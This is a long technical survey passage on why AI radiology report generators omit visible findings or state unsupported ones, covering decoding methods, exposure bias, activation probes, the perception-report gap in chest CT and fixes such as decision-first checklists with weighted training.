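Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found a similar problem in machine translation. The most probable translation had so little of the total probability that choosing it was almost arbitrary, and random samples matched the statistics of real translations better than beam search did. The same applies to reports. If a report has eight sentences, and the most probable version of each has a probability of 0.40, the report made of those versions has a probability of 0.40⁸, or about 1 in 1,500.

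Highly probable text can also lack content. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that beam search with LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, often produced an introduction such as "Here is a list of different ways to brew coffee" without the list. In chest X-ray reporting, *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) mentions early experiments in which nucleus sampling gave more specific and varied findings than beam search. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable candidates. Zhang and colleagues also found that beam search produced less varied sets of reports than ordinary sampling, and that the best report in a beam search set was usually worse than the best in a sampled set.

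### How a false statement affects the rest of the report

Once greedy decoding has written "No pleural effusion", the model is much less likely to mention the effusion in a later sentence or in the impression. Suppose the training data contain 100 films that the model cannot distinguish from the current one. Radiologists reported an effusion on 60 of them and wrote "No pleural effusion" for the other 40. The impression mentions an effusion in 45 of the first 60 reports, but in only one of the other 40.

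Before the model writes about the pleura, the chance that the impression will mention an effusion is 46%. After the model writes that there is no effusion, the chance falls to 2.5%. The denial also makes other sentences that might have mentioned the effusion, such as one about the base of the left lung, less likely to do so.

In the training data, "No pleural effusion" was good evidence about the patient because a radiologist had examined the film before writing it. When the model generates this sentence, the image is unchanged and the sentence adds no new information about the patient, but the model gives it the same weight as a radiologist's statement.

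This is an example of exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, the earlier tokens always come from a real report, a method called teacher forcing. The model therefore gets little practice continuing from its own mistakes.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested an assumption once common among researchers, that these mistakes would accumulate until the text became incoherent. Models trained on Wikipedia scored almost the same when continuing their own text as when continuing real text, and the gap did not grow with longer openings. Even after an opening of randomly ordered words, the models returned to fairly normal prose.

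That result is strong evidence against a collapse in fluency, but it is little evidence about factual accuracy, because the scores measured the quality and variety of the wording and a model can continue a false statement in good prose. Research has found that factual errors do tend to lead to more errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly and then defended with false explanations. When asked about those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can write a false statement to support an earlier answer even when it can recognize the statement as false.

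Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested more directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Then they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring checked only whether each new step was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate after one with errors. The effect may depend on how difficult each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used some of the same models and found that they stayed accurate when keeping a counter, which only required adding one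 each time, where they had failed at the running total.

In longer factual answers, larger models make fewer errors overall, but one error is a stronger sign that another will follow. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims by models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The error rate after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. These figures imply that the largest model's error rate after an unsupported claim was about 50%, still lower than the smallest model's rate after a supported one.

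Some of this clustering could occur because difficult facts tend to appear together. Chakrabarti therefore also used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities after the first error, which removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims. He also found that a common warning signal, variation in meaning between repeated answers, was about 30% weaker for follow-on errors than for the first error in a series. A tool that uses uncertainty to detect errors may therefore miss those that follow from an earlier one.

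None of these experiments used X-rays. In X-ray reporting, the image remains available at every step and could counteract a false sentence. *DRRG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows what accumulation might look like in a radiology report. The reference described a moderately enlarged heart and no definite infiltrates or effusion, and stated that no old films were available. An ordinary model reported "some patchy areas of alveolar infiltrate". It then wrote that the lungs looked slightly worse than the day before, that infection could not be excluded, and that a small left effusion would be difficult to exclude. Reporting the infiltrate may have led to the later statements, but the model may also have misread the image in a way that made all of these statements likely from the start.

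### Two reports of one film

The sampled and greedy reports that Zhang and colleagues print for one MIMIC-CXR film, mentioned earlier, differ from each other as well as from the radiologist's report:

| | Radiologist | Sampled report | Greedy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Mildly enlarged | Mildly enlarged | Substantially enlarged |
| Lung vessels | Mildly engorged | Not mentioned | Some elevation of venous pressure |
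| Rounded opacity, right lung base | Present | Denied ("The lungs are clear") | Not mentioned |
| Catheter tip | Right atrium | Where the superior vena cava meets the right atrium | Middle of the superior vena cava |

The sampled report gives the correct heart size, while the greedy report describes raised pressure in the lung veins, which fits the engorged vessels. The model could therefore produce both correct statements for this film, but neither report contained both.

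A report's opening can also shape what follows. The first sentence of the greedy report makes an unsupported comparison with an earlier study, and the word "again" at the start of the second ("Again there is substantial enlargement") continues the error.

The radiologist thought the rounded opacity could be edema or possibly an abscess. A third report, which the selection method chose from eight samples, also omits the opacity, although it mentions edema and has a perfect CheXbert F1 of 1.0. An omission that recurs in all three reports is harder to explain by one unlucky token. Still, this case is only an illustration and cannot show which errors led to others. Researchers could test whether one error leads to others by changing one early sentence, keeping the image the same and regenerating the rest of the report, much as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals.

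### Late corrections and reasoning before writing

A model can still recover from some omissions, so "no mechanism for recovery" is too strong. If it has not yet mentioned an effusion, it can do so in any later sentence, and the finished report will be correct. But once it has written "No pleural effusion", it can only contradict itself. An impression of "small left effusion" would alert a careful reader, but the false sentence would remain in the report.

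Models rarely correct their own errors without prompting. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, cite experiments by Tsui on 14 open models. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when they came from someone else. The average failure rate was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models were therefore able to correct their errors, but ordinary decoding seldom triggered this ability. Training on radiology reports probably does little to teach this, since radiologists usually fix a mistake before signing instead of leaving it in the report and correcting it in the next sentence.

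Another option is for the model to write out its reasoning first, so that it can change its conclusion before writing the report. In the running-total task, this removed the effect of earlier errors. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling non-reasoning models to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

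The results for chest X-rays are less encouraging. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained to write only reports and the other to write text reasoning first. On MIMIC-CXR, the reasoning raised CheXbert micro-F1 slightly, from 0.537 to 0.545, but lowered GREEN from 0.335 to 0.314. Adding close-up views of parts of the X-ray to the reasoning raised GREEN to only 0.320. GREEN reached 0.360 after further training that rewarded correct findings, so that gain cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

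The model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, and the reasoning can contain the same kinds of error. In one case, the model described a mildly enlarged heart in its reasoning and repeated this in the report, although the reference did not mention it. Across 100 cases, the reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the claims in the final reports, whether or not those claims were correct. But of 449 findings that the reasoning described as present or possible, the reports omitted 23, including eight devices and four cases of pulmonary edema.

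### Filling in words in order of confidence

DRRG, the model that Zhou and colleagues built, uses discrete diffusion instead of writing from left to right. It starts with 100 blanks (masked tokens) and fills them in over 72 steps. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank, using the image and any words already in place on either side. It keeps the most probable predictions, one or two per step on average, and leaves the other positions blank for the next step.

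Zhou and colleagues' update rule applies only to positions that are still blank, and it has no step that removes a token once the model has kept it. Zhou and colleagues describe this as iterative refinement and write that the model can revise low-confidence tokens, but it can revise only its tentative predictions. Like an ordinary model, it cannot withdraw a word it has kept. Their discussion of report length supports this reading. They warn that if the model has to keep too many tokens per step, it may keep doubtful ones too early and leave errors in the final report.

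The paper's main example of a correction also fits this reading. At step 48, the draft says "focal consolidation concerning for pneumonia" and then says that effusion or pneumothorax "is detected". By step 72, the same passage starts with "No", which makes all three findings absent, as in the reference. The model only had to settle the word in front of the findings, without replacing any of the words that name them.

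The change of order may still help, because DRRG can leave a doubtful word until it has more context, whereas an ordinary model has to choose the first word before it writes the rest of the sentence. However, DRRG still picks the most probable token for each position. In the effusion example, it might delay the choice between "No" and the four other opening words, but it would still choose "No" unless the added context made another word more probable.

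With a language model of only 0.6 billion parameters, DRRG scored 0.549 on CheXbert F1 for MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.520 for the next best model. Its GREEN score was 0.360, compared with 0.320 for the next best. The comparison did not include MAIRA-2, CheXagent-2 or MedGemma. Unlike most ordinary models, DRRG also has a classifier that predicts 14 findings from the image and adds the result to the visual information. Zhou and colleagues trained this classifier on CheXbert labels, so it could raise CheXbert F1 regardless of the order in which DRRG writes the text. Increasing the classifier's weight in training from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the score by 0.060, about twice DRRG's lead over the next best model.

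A fairer test compares DRRG without this classifier to a left-to-right model with the same image encoder and a language model of the same size. The diffusion model scored higher on BLEU-4 (0.204 vs. 0.192) and ROUGE-L (0.335 vs. 0.300), but these scores measure word overlap and do not show whether it omitted or invented fewer findings.

DRRG's fixed starting length creates another risk of omission. About 14% of the training reports had 100 tokens or more, too many to fit. Zhou and colleagues tried longer starting lengths, but the scores fell.

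Even a perfect method of revising text would not remove errors that come from the model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) does not assume next-word prediction in its analysis of how models learn to produce false statements. If a model gives a visible effusion a probability of only 0.05, it will usually report no effusion, whatever order it writes the words in.

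## Why visible findings go missing from reports

A model can assign a low probability to mentioning a visible effusion for three reasons. The image encoder may not have captured the effusion. The language model may represent the effusion in its internal activations (the vectors it computes at each layer), but with too little effect on the wording. Or training may have made normal wording so probable that the evidence in the image cannot outweigh it. The last two reasons overlap, because a strong bias toward normal wording is one reason a model might represent a finding without reporting it.

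The remedy depends on why the model omitted the finding. A better encoder will not help much if the model already represents the finding internally. Reports alone rarely show the cause. *RadSight* (2026) notes that a wrong report can result from poor visual perception, weak diagnostic reasoning or weak language generation.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A second question can sometimes show that a model could have reported a finding it left out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pasted an obvious foreign object onto 12 chest images. Every model mentioned the object far less often when asked to count something, such as ribs, than when asked an open question about the same image. But a question can also prompt a false "yes", so researchers look for more direct evidence inside the model.

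Researchers keep the model fixed and train a probe, a small classifier, on its activations to predict whether a finding is present. Suppose a model's reports mention a pneumothorax on 40 of 100 films that show one, and a probe trained on other patients' films identifies 75 of the 100 with no more false alarms. The activations must then contain evidence for some of the cases that the reports missed. The condition about false alarms is essential because any classifier can find more cases by labeling more films positive. The 25 cases that the probe missed are harder to interpret. The encoder may not have captured the pneumothorax, or the activations may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract.

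A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information when it writes, because the probe learned from labeled examples and may rely on something that merely accompanies the finding. It also does not prove that the information can be used to correct the output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probes could decode errors from the activations of medical language models, but pushing the activations in a fixed direction did not correct the errors.

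Most probe studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

### Findings the encoder does not capture

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, trained probes at every layer of 14 medical models. One of their three tasks was to recognize pneumonia on X-rays of children aged one to five. For ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, a probe on the encoder's output was 74.5% accurate, and the whole model's answers were 73.7% accurate after training on the task, so little information was lost between the encoder and the answer. Training the same encoder directly as a classifier raised accuracy to 88.3%. The results for MedGemma 1.5 4B were similar, at 69.9%, 70.0% and 85.2% in the same order.

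The images must have contained the missing information, since the encoder could learn to extract it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker encoding to training on text, which rewards the encoder only for helping to predict the next word. The 14 models did worst on X-rays, averaging 76% accuracy, compared with 81% on CT images and 86% on breast ultrasound. The X-ray task was to distinguish pneumonia from normal in young children, so the result shows that encoders can be the weak point but not how often they cause omissions in adult reports.

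### Yes/no questions about pneumothorax

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) examined a failure that seems to lie partly beyond the encoder. They asked five open models 6,048 yes/no questions about films from the public ChestX-ray14 collection. For each of seven findings, they used 432 films with the finding and 432 without it, spread evenly across both sexes and three age groups. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be 50% accurate.

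Overall accuracy ranged from 50% for MedVLM-R1, which almost always answered "no", to 70% for MedGemma-4B. Differences between individual findings were much larger. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu-7B detected 67%. Qwen also missed all 432 effusions but detected 40% of infiltrations, which are hazy areas in the lung. MedGemma detected 95% of atelectasis cases but also reported atelectasis on 68% of films without it.

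Kale and Bajwa tested several simpler explanations for the pneumothorax result. Qwen detected no pneumothorax cases under four prompts, and none of 100 cases at full image resolution. A version of Qwen ten times larger detected only 19 of the 432. A prompt that forced a one-word answer raised HuatuoGPT's recall to 79% for nodules but only 6% for pneumothorax. False positives for nodules rose by about as much as recall, so the prompt made the model more likely to answer "yes" without making it better at distinguishing films with nodules from those without.

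Software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from the original reports, and some of the labels are wrong. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT and Qwen again detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest.

Kale and Bajwa calculated P(Yes), the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On ChestX-ray14 films with a pneumothorax, Qwen's average was 0.026, far below the 0.5 at which the answer changes. Kale and Bajwa also trained probes on the activations from which each model produced its answer.

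| Model | Recall, ChestX-ray14 | Recall, SIIM-ACR | P(Yes), ChestX-ray14 | Probe AUROC, ChestX-ray14 | Probe AUROC, no chest drain | Probe AUROC, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 47% | 0.368 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 86% | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.253 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.026 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

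Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and a probe can learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. The column for films without a drain tests for this. When Kale and Bajwa used only the 92 positive films without a visible drain, every model's score fell, and the scores for HuatuoGPT and Qwen dropped below chance. In another check, removing the part of the activations that best indicated a drain changed the scores by at most 0.067, which suggests a smaller effect. The first check used few films and relied on a model to judge which films showed drains.

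Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because radiologists outlined the pneumothorax itself. There, the probe scored 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, the two failing models. Both scores are well above chance but lower than those for Lingshu and MedGemma. An outline confirms the pneumothorax but does not rule out a drain on the same film, so drains could still account for some of the result. The evidence therefore fits the mixed explanation that Kale and Bajwa also favor, in which Qwen and HuatuoGPT represent pneumothorax weakly and their answers do not reflect even the information they do represent.

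The study tested models on yes/no questions, not full reports. Most of the models were small and from an earlier generation, and none was a dedicated report generator such as MAIRA-2. Models may miss more findings when writing full reports. In the Seoul study, Lingshu's reports missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, although in this study it detected most cases when asked directly. The films and possibly the model versions differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

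### The perception–report gap in chest CT

The perception–report gap is the difference between the findings that a probe can recover from a model's activations and those included in its reports. The best measurements come from chest CT, which is three-dimensional. Unless stated otherwise, the CT studies below use CT-RATE, a public collection with labels for 18 abnormalities.

*SelfCue* (Liang, Yang et al., 2026) measured AUROC at successive stages of a CT report generator. It was 0.848 at the encoder's output and stayed between 0.839 and 0.848 in the language model's layers. It fell to 0.739 for the finished reports, which were scored with software that gives each abnormality a probability based on the text. The drop was similar with a different encoder (0.100) and a different language model (0.112).

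Some of this drop comes from comparing a graded score with a written statement. A probe can rate a scan as 30% or 60% likely to show an effusion, whereas a report usually either states the effusion or does not. If the probe's scores for scans with and without an abnormality followed two bell curves of equal width, converting them to the best possible yes/no answers would by itself lower the AUROC from 0.848 to about 0.77. F1 is a fairer comparison because it uses yes/no decisions for both. With the best threshold for each abnormality, the reports scored 0.482, and the published figures imply about 0.58 for the probe, so a gap remains, though the fall in AUROC probably exaggerates it.

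Another way to measure the gap is to compare a model's reports with its answers to direct questions. *Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this for five CT models, and all five had a higher F1 when asked about each disease separately. The most extreme case was HuluMed-7B, whose recall was 87.2% for direct questions and 15.4% in reports. But its precision was 33.4% for the questions and 52.5% in the reports, so much of the extra recall came from answering "yes" too readily.

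*Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (Lee, Janizek and Hong, 2026) separates how readily a model reports a finding from how well it can recognize it. The paper compares a model trained to write reports directly with a probe trained to predict the same findings from the model's visual tokens. The reports had an F1 of 0.393. When the probe had to report each finding exactly as often as the reports did, it scored 0.476. With better thresholds, it scored 0.603. About 0.08 of the 0.21 gap therefore came from reporting findings on the wrong scans. The other 0.13 came from the additional findings the probe reported at better thresholds, so the model's largest problem was that it reported abnormalities too rarely.

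Liang and colleagues tried to close the gap by feeding the probe's predictions back to the model. SelfCue turns them into a sentence listing the likely abnormalities and adds it to the prompt. It then uses contrastive decoding, which adjusts token probabilities by comparing predictions made with and without a piece of evidence, here the added sentence. The adjusted score for each token is

s = s_with + α(s_with − s_without)

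so a larger α gives the listed abnormalities more influence. F1 rose from 0.395 for the original generator to 0.430 when a retrained version received the sentence, and to 0.481 with contrastive decoding at α = 1.

The method also copied the probe's mistakes into the reports. Contrastive decoding raised the share of correctly listed abnormalities that appeared in the report from 70% to 90%, but it also raised the share of wrongly listed ones from 61% to 86%. When the researchers supplied the correct labels instead, F1 reached 0.869, so the probe's accuracy was the main limit. They then trained a second model on SelfCue's reports, and this model could work without the probe. Its F1 was slightly lower, at 0.462, but it repeated fewer of the probe's errors.

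### Rare findings and the pull toward normal wording

A model can report abnormalities too rarely even if its probabilities are correct. Suppose a finding occurs on 2% of films, and a film's appearance is 20 times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. The odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of about 29%. If the model has one standard wording for each possibility, greedy decoding will report the finding as absent. For a finding that occurs on 30% of films, equally strong evidence gives a probability of about 90%, and greedy decoding will report it as present.

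Real collections are about this uneven, a problem known as class imbalance. According to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), 31.6% of MIMIC-CXR images have the label "no finding", compared with 1.8% for fractures and 0.9% for pleural conditions other than effusion. These labels are broad, and most individual pathologies appear on fewer than 1% of images in such collections, according to *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A model therefore has few examples from which to learn what a rare finding looks like, and it starts with a low probability of mentioning one. *MonteRET* (2026) similarly argues that the ordinary training loss makes less common conditions harder to identify on chest CT.

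The SelfCue results are consistent with this. The probe outperformed the original reports most on the six rarest abnormalities. SelfCue raised F1 on those six from 0.359 to 0.463, but only from 0.598 to 0.635 on the six most common.

Stock phrases can make the problem worse. Radiologists often rule out two findings together, as in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". *RadJEPA* (2026) describes generated chest X-ray reports that ruled out both findings when the reference report clearly described one of them. Pneumothorax is usually absent, so a model that has learned the phrase as a unit may also rule out an effusion that is present.

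Some models also write a normal report by default. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) replaced the X-ray with a blank image, and MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-3B all produced reports without abnormal findings. As the paper notes, a normal report is a reasonable response to a blank image. The test does not show that these models ignore a real X-ray, but a faint finding may provide too little evidence to change the default report. Selecting the most typical of several generated reports can strengthen the tendency toward normal reports.

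Models also learn to omit findings that radiologists deliberately leave out. If radiologists seldom mention old rib fractures, for example, a model that omits them is accurately reproducing a pattern in its training reports. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own model.

One response to class imbalance is to give rare findings more weight in training. Gu and colleagues weighted each sentence by the rarest finding it mentioned. On MIMIC-CXR, their model had a recall of 0.516, compared with 0.468 for the model with the previous best F1, but its precision was slightly lower (0.527 compared with 0.549). They also changed how the model used side views and earlier reports, so the weighting may explain only part of the gain in recall.

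### Deciding on findings before writing

Lee and colleagues applied the extra weight to explicit decisions instead of sentences. Their method, decision-first generation, makes a CT model first answer "yes" or "no" for each of the 18 findings, then write brief notes on the findings, including their locations, and finally write the report. The answers, notes and report form a single sequence, so the answers influence every word that follows.

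Three versions of a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, were trained on the same CT data. On 3,039 test volumes, F1 was 0.391 for the version that wrote reports directly, 0.540 for the version that wrote notes first, and 0.625 for the decision-first version.

The weight controls how much evidence the model needs before it answers "yes". Let η be the true probability of a finding given the scan, and let q be the model's probability of answering "yes". If training multiplies the loss on positive answers by c, the expected loss is

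L(q) = −cη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives cη/q = (1 − η)/(1 − q), so the loss is smallest at

q* = cη / (cη + 1 − η)

Greedy decoding answers "yes" when q* is above 1/2. This happens when cη is greater than 1 − η, or equivalently when η is greater than 1/(1 + c). To make the model answer "yes" above a chosen threshold τ, set τ = 1/(1 + c) and solve for c:

c = (1 − τ)/τ

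A threshold of 0.2 gives a weight of c = 4. If a model gives a rare finding a probability of 0.29, this weight raises q* to about 0.62, which changes the model's output from "no" to "yes".

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold for each finding that gave the best F1 on training-set patients not used to train the probe. The weights ranged from 1.18 for pleural effusion to 5.40 for pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. F1 was 0.847 for pleural effusion and 0.555 for pericardial effusion, compared with 0.818 and 0.369 for the version that wrote notes first. The thresholds do not reflect how dangerous it is to miss each finding, so a hospital that took this into account might choose different ones.

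To test whether the model needed both the checklist and the weights, Lee and colleagues continued training a notes-first model in four ways:

| Training | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| Notes with weights | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Checklist without weights | 0.505 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Checklist with weights | 0.592 | 0.556 | 0.664 |

With the unweighted checklist, the model produced too few "yes" answers. Its probabilities ranked the scans as well as the weighted version's did, but many correct findings fell below the default threshold of one half, so they were marked "no" and the report omitted them. Without the checklist, the weights could act only on the names of findings in the notes. The notes had no fixed position for a "yes" or "no" answer, so the weights made the model name more findings, including more wrong ones.

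Wang and colleagues appear to contradict this. Listing the positive findings first, without any weights, raised F1 by 5 to 13 points in all five of their CT models. However, they compared it with writing reports directly, whereas every model in the table already wrote notes about findings first. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) also found a large gain from planning the findings in advance. Its system reached an F1 of 41.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 23.7 for an earlier system with the same fixed CT encoder, but the two systems also generated text by different methods.

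Lee and colleagues then changed individual checklist answers to test whether the report depended on them, which a probe cannot establish. When they changed a "no" to "yes", the report stated the finding in 92% of cases. When they changed a "yes" to "no", the report stated the finding in only 5.4%. The report matched the new answer even when that answer was wrong, so an error in the checklist usually becomes an error in the report.

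With the checklist and weights, the reports matched the probe's F1 of 0.628 on a corrected test set. This closes the measured gap in reporting whether 18 findings are present, but not in describing them. In 901 cases, the reference placed a finding on one side of the body and the generated report mentioned it. The finding was described as bilateral in 51% of those cases.

### Why text scores fell as recall rose

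The decision-first reports stated more of the correct findings but matched the wording of the reference reports less closely. Compared with direct reporting, BLEU-4 fell from 0.279 to 0.237, ROUGE-L from 0.412 to 0.364, and a newer version of RadGraph-F1 from 0.237 to 0.191.

Lee and colleagues traced this to templates, the standard openings and lists of normal statements that radiologists reuse. In one experiment, they corrected the findings in a model's notes before it wrote the report. F1 rose from 0.540 to 0.959, but the text scores changed modestly. In another, they gave a model the radiologist's choice of template while keeping its yes/no answers fixed. The RadGraph score rose by 0.109, but F1 rose by only 0.0002.

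The text scores therefore depended heavily on whether the model reproduced the radiologist's usual normal statements. Direct training rewards reproducing them, which probably explains why the direct-report model scored higher while missing more abnormalities. GREEN had the same weakness. Its score rose from 0.469 to 0.517 when the researchers supplied the template's usual first sentence, although the model's decisions had not changed. Of the findings that GREEN counted as matches, 88% were statements that something was normal.

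### The missing measurement for chest X-ray reports

No published study appears to have measured the perception–report gap for full chest X-ray reports. Kale and Bajwa probed X-ray models but asked only yes/no questions. The studies by Liang and Lee compared probes with full reports, but they used CT scans. X-rays show less detail than CT, and structures overlap in the image, so the encoder could account for a larger share of omissions.

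The closest study, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026), altered models' activations as the models wrote chest X-ray reports. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. They switched features off one at a time to find which affected errors, then suppressed the harmful ones and strengthened the helpful ones. In 3,314 reports by a model called RadVLM, missed findings fell from 7,888 to 7,234, but false findings rose from 5,305 to 6,417.

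This shows that changes inside the model can bring omitted findings into the report. But the model added 1.7 false findings for every missed finding it recovered, so the change may have made it more likely to report abnormalities without making better use of the image. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a similar technique to identify features in MAIRA-2 and steer its reports, which also differs from comparing what a probe can recover with what the reports state.

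Indirect evidence suggests that some omissions arise after the X-ray encoder. Seibold and colleagues compared an ordinary report generator with a system that predicts the findings separately. Both were trained with the same encoder and data, and their language models were the same size. The ordinary generator scored lower on every measure.

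## Why reports state findings the image does not show

A model can misread a film, but many unsupported findings come from the text already in the report, the radiologists' habits reflected in the training reports, or the clinical information in the prompt. A model's language prior is the probability it assigns to wording based on text patterns alone, regardless of the image. The prior that makes "no pleural effusion" more likely on an abnormal film can also make "mild pulmonary edema" more likely on a film without edema.

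### Findings that often occur together

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a model that has written "cardiomegaly" may add pulmonary edema without visual evidence because the two findings often appear in the same reports. They describe the same risk for effusion and atelectasis.

Some use of these pairings is reasonable. Suppose edema appears in 40% of the training reports that mention cardiomegaly and in 10% of the others. A new film shows a faint haziness that is twice as common in patients with edema as in those without it. If the model has already written "cardiomegaly", the haziness raises the odds of edema from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%. If the model has written that the heart is normal, the haziness raises the odds only from 10:90 to 20:90, a probability of 18%. If each possibility has one standard wording, greedy decoding produces a report of edema in the first case and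 of no edema in the second.

A radiologist might weigh the same film similarly. But even if all these numbers are right, 43 of every 100 such reports would describe edema in a patient who has none. If the model was also wrong about the heart, that error made a false report of edema more likely.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Srivastava and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and do not report a direct test. Such a test would take films without edema and compare how often a model reports edema after "cardiomegaly" and after "the heart is normal".

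*HalluCXR* (2026) found that six models most often invented lung opacity, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, which are all common findings. The models missed 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraces, which are rarer. This pattern is consistent with a bias toward common findings, which could arise without one finding influencing another. The study also counted more invented findings (22,560) than omissions (13,542), whereas RadMatch found the opposite for dedicated report generators. HalluCXR's prompt may have contributed to this difference by encouraging the models to speculate.

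Errors that follow strong associations may be especially hard to detect. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), text-only language models answered each factual question ten times. The more strongly the training data linked the names in a question and its answer, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when they were wrong. For the strongest links, most methods for detecting errors did barely better than chance.

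### Declining attention to the image

A language model's attention layers control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each layer has several heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the visual tokens, the prompt and the text written so far. Srivastava and colleagues measured how much weight goes to the image with a score called Layer-Averaged Max Attention, or LAMA:

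LAMAₜ(S) = (1/L) ∑ₗ maxₕ ∑ᵢ Aₜ(l, h, i)

Here Aₜ(l, h, i) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i when the model generates token t. The inner sum covers the tokens in a chosen set S, such as all the visual tokens, and L is the number of layers. LAMA is the highest total weight that any head gives the set in each layer, averaged over the layers. In a two-layer model where the highest weights on the image were 0.5 and 0.3, LAMA would be 0.4.

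Srivastava and colleagues calculated LAMA for LLaVA-Rad on 100 random X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR test set. As each report grew longer, attention to the image fell and attention to the generated text rose. CheXagent-2 showed the same decline. The researchers conclude that the language prior has more influence later in a report, and they suggest that this leads to co-occurrence errors.

Attention weights alone cannot establish that. Part of the decline in attention to the image occurs because the text grows while the number of visual tokens stays the same. Suppose a model has 256 visual tokens and a 44-token prompt, and a head always gives every token equal weight. The image's share of the weight falls from 85% at the first word to 51% after 200 generated tokens.

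A lower attention weight on the image can be harmless. The model needs the image to choose between "small" and "no", but hardly needs it to write "effusion" after "pleural". The activations for earlier words can also carry information from the image, so a head that attends to those words may still use the image indirectly.

Research on ordinary photographs suggests that the decline in attention to the image has causes besides the growing length of the text. *IKOD* (2025) measured the decline in eight general-purpose models. Between the first and last parts of the text, attention to the image fell by 53% in InternVL3, 80% in LLaVA-OneVision and 26% in InstructBLIP. If growing text were the only cause, InstructBLIP should have shown one of the largest declines, because it has only 32 visual tokens.

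*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image were markedly more likely to be hallucinated. But this association could appear even if attention had no effect on accuracy, because models may describe obvious objects first and doubtful ones later.

Changing the attention and checking whether the errors change would give stronger evidence. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) also found that attention to the image predicted hallucination in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. But in one of its examples, PAI, an existing method of adjusting attention, made a correct caption wrong by adding a giraffe statue and a boat.

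### Comparisons with studies the model never received

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference report that describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" to show how models learn to invent comparisons. The radiologist had seen the earlier film, but a model that receives only the current one cannot determine whether the pneumothorax is new. The training loss still rewards the model for predicting the phrase, so it learns to write such phrases about as often as radiologists do.

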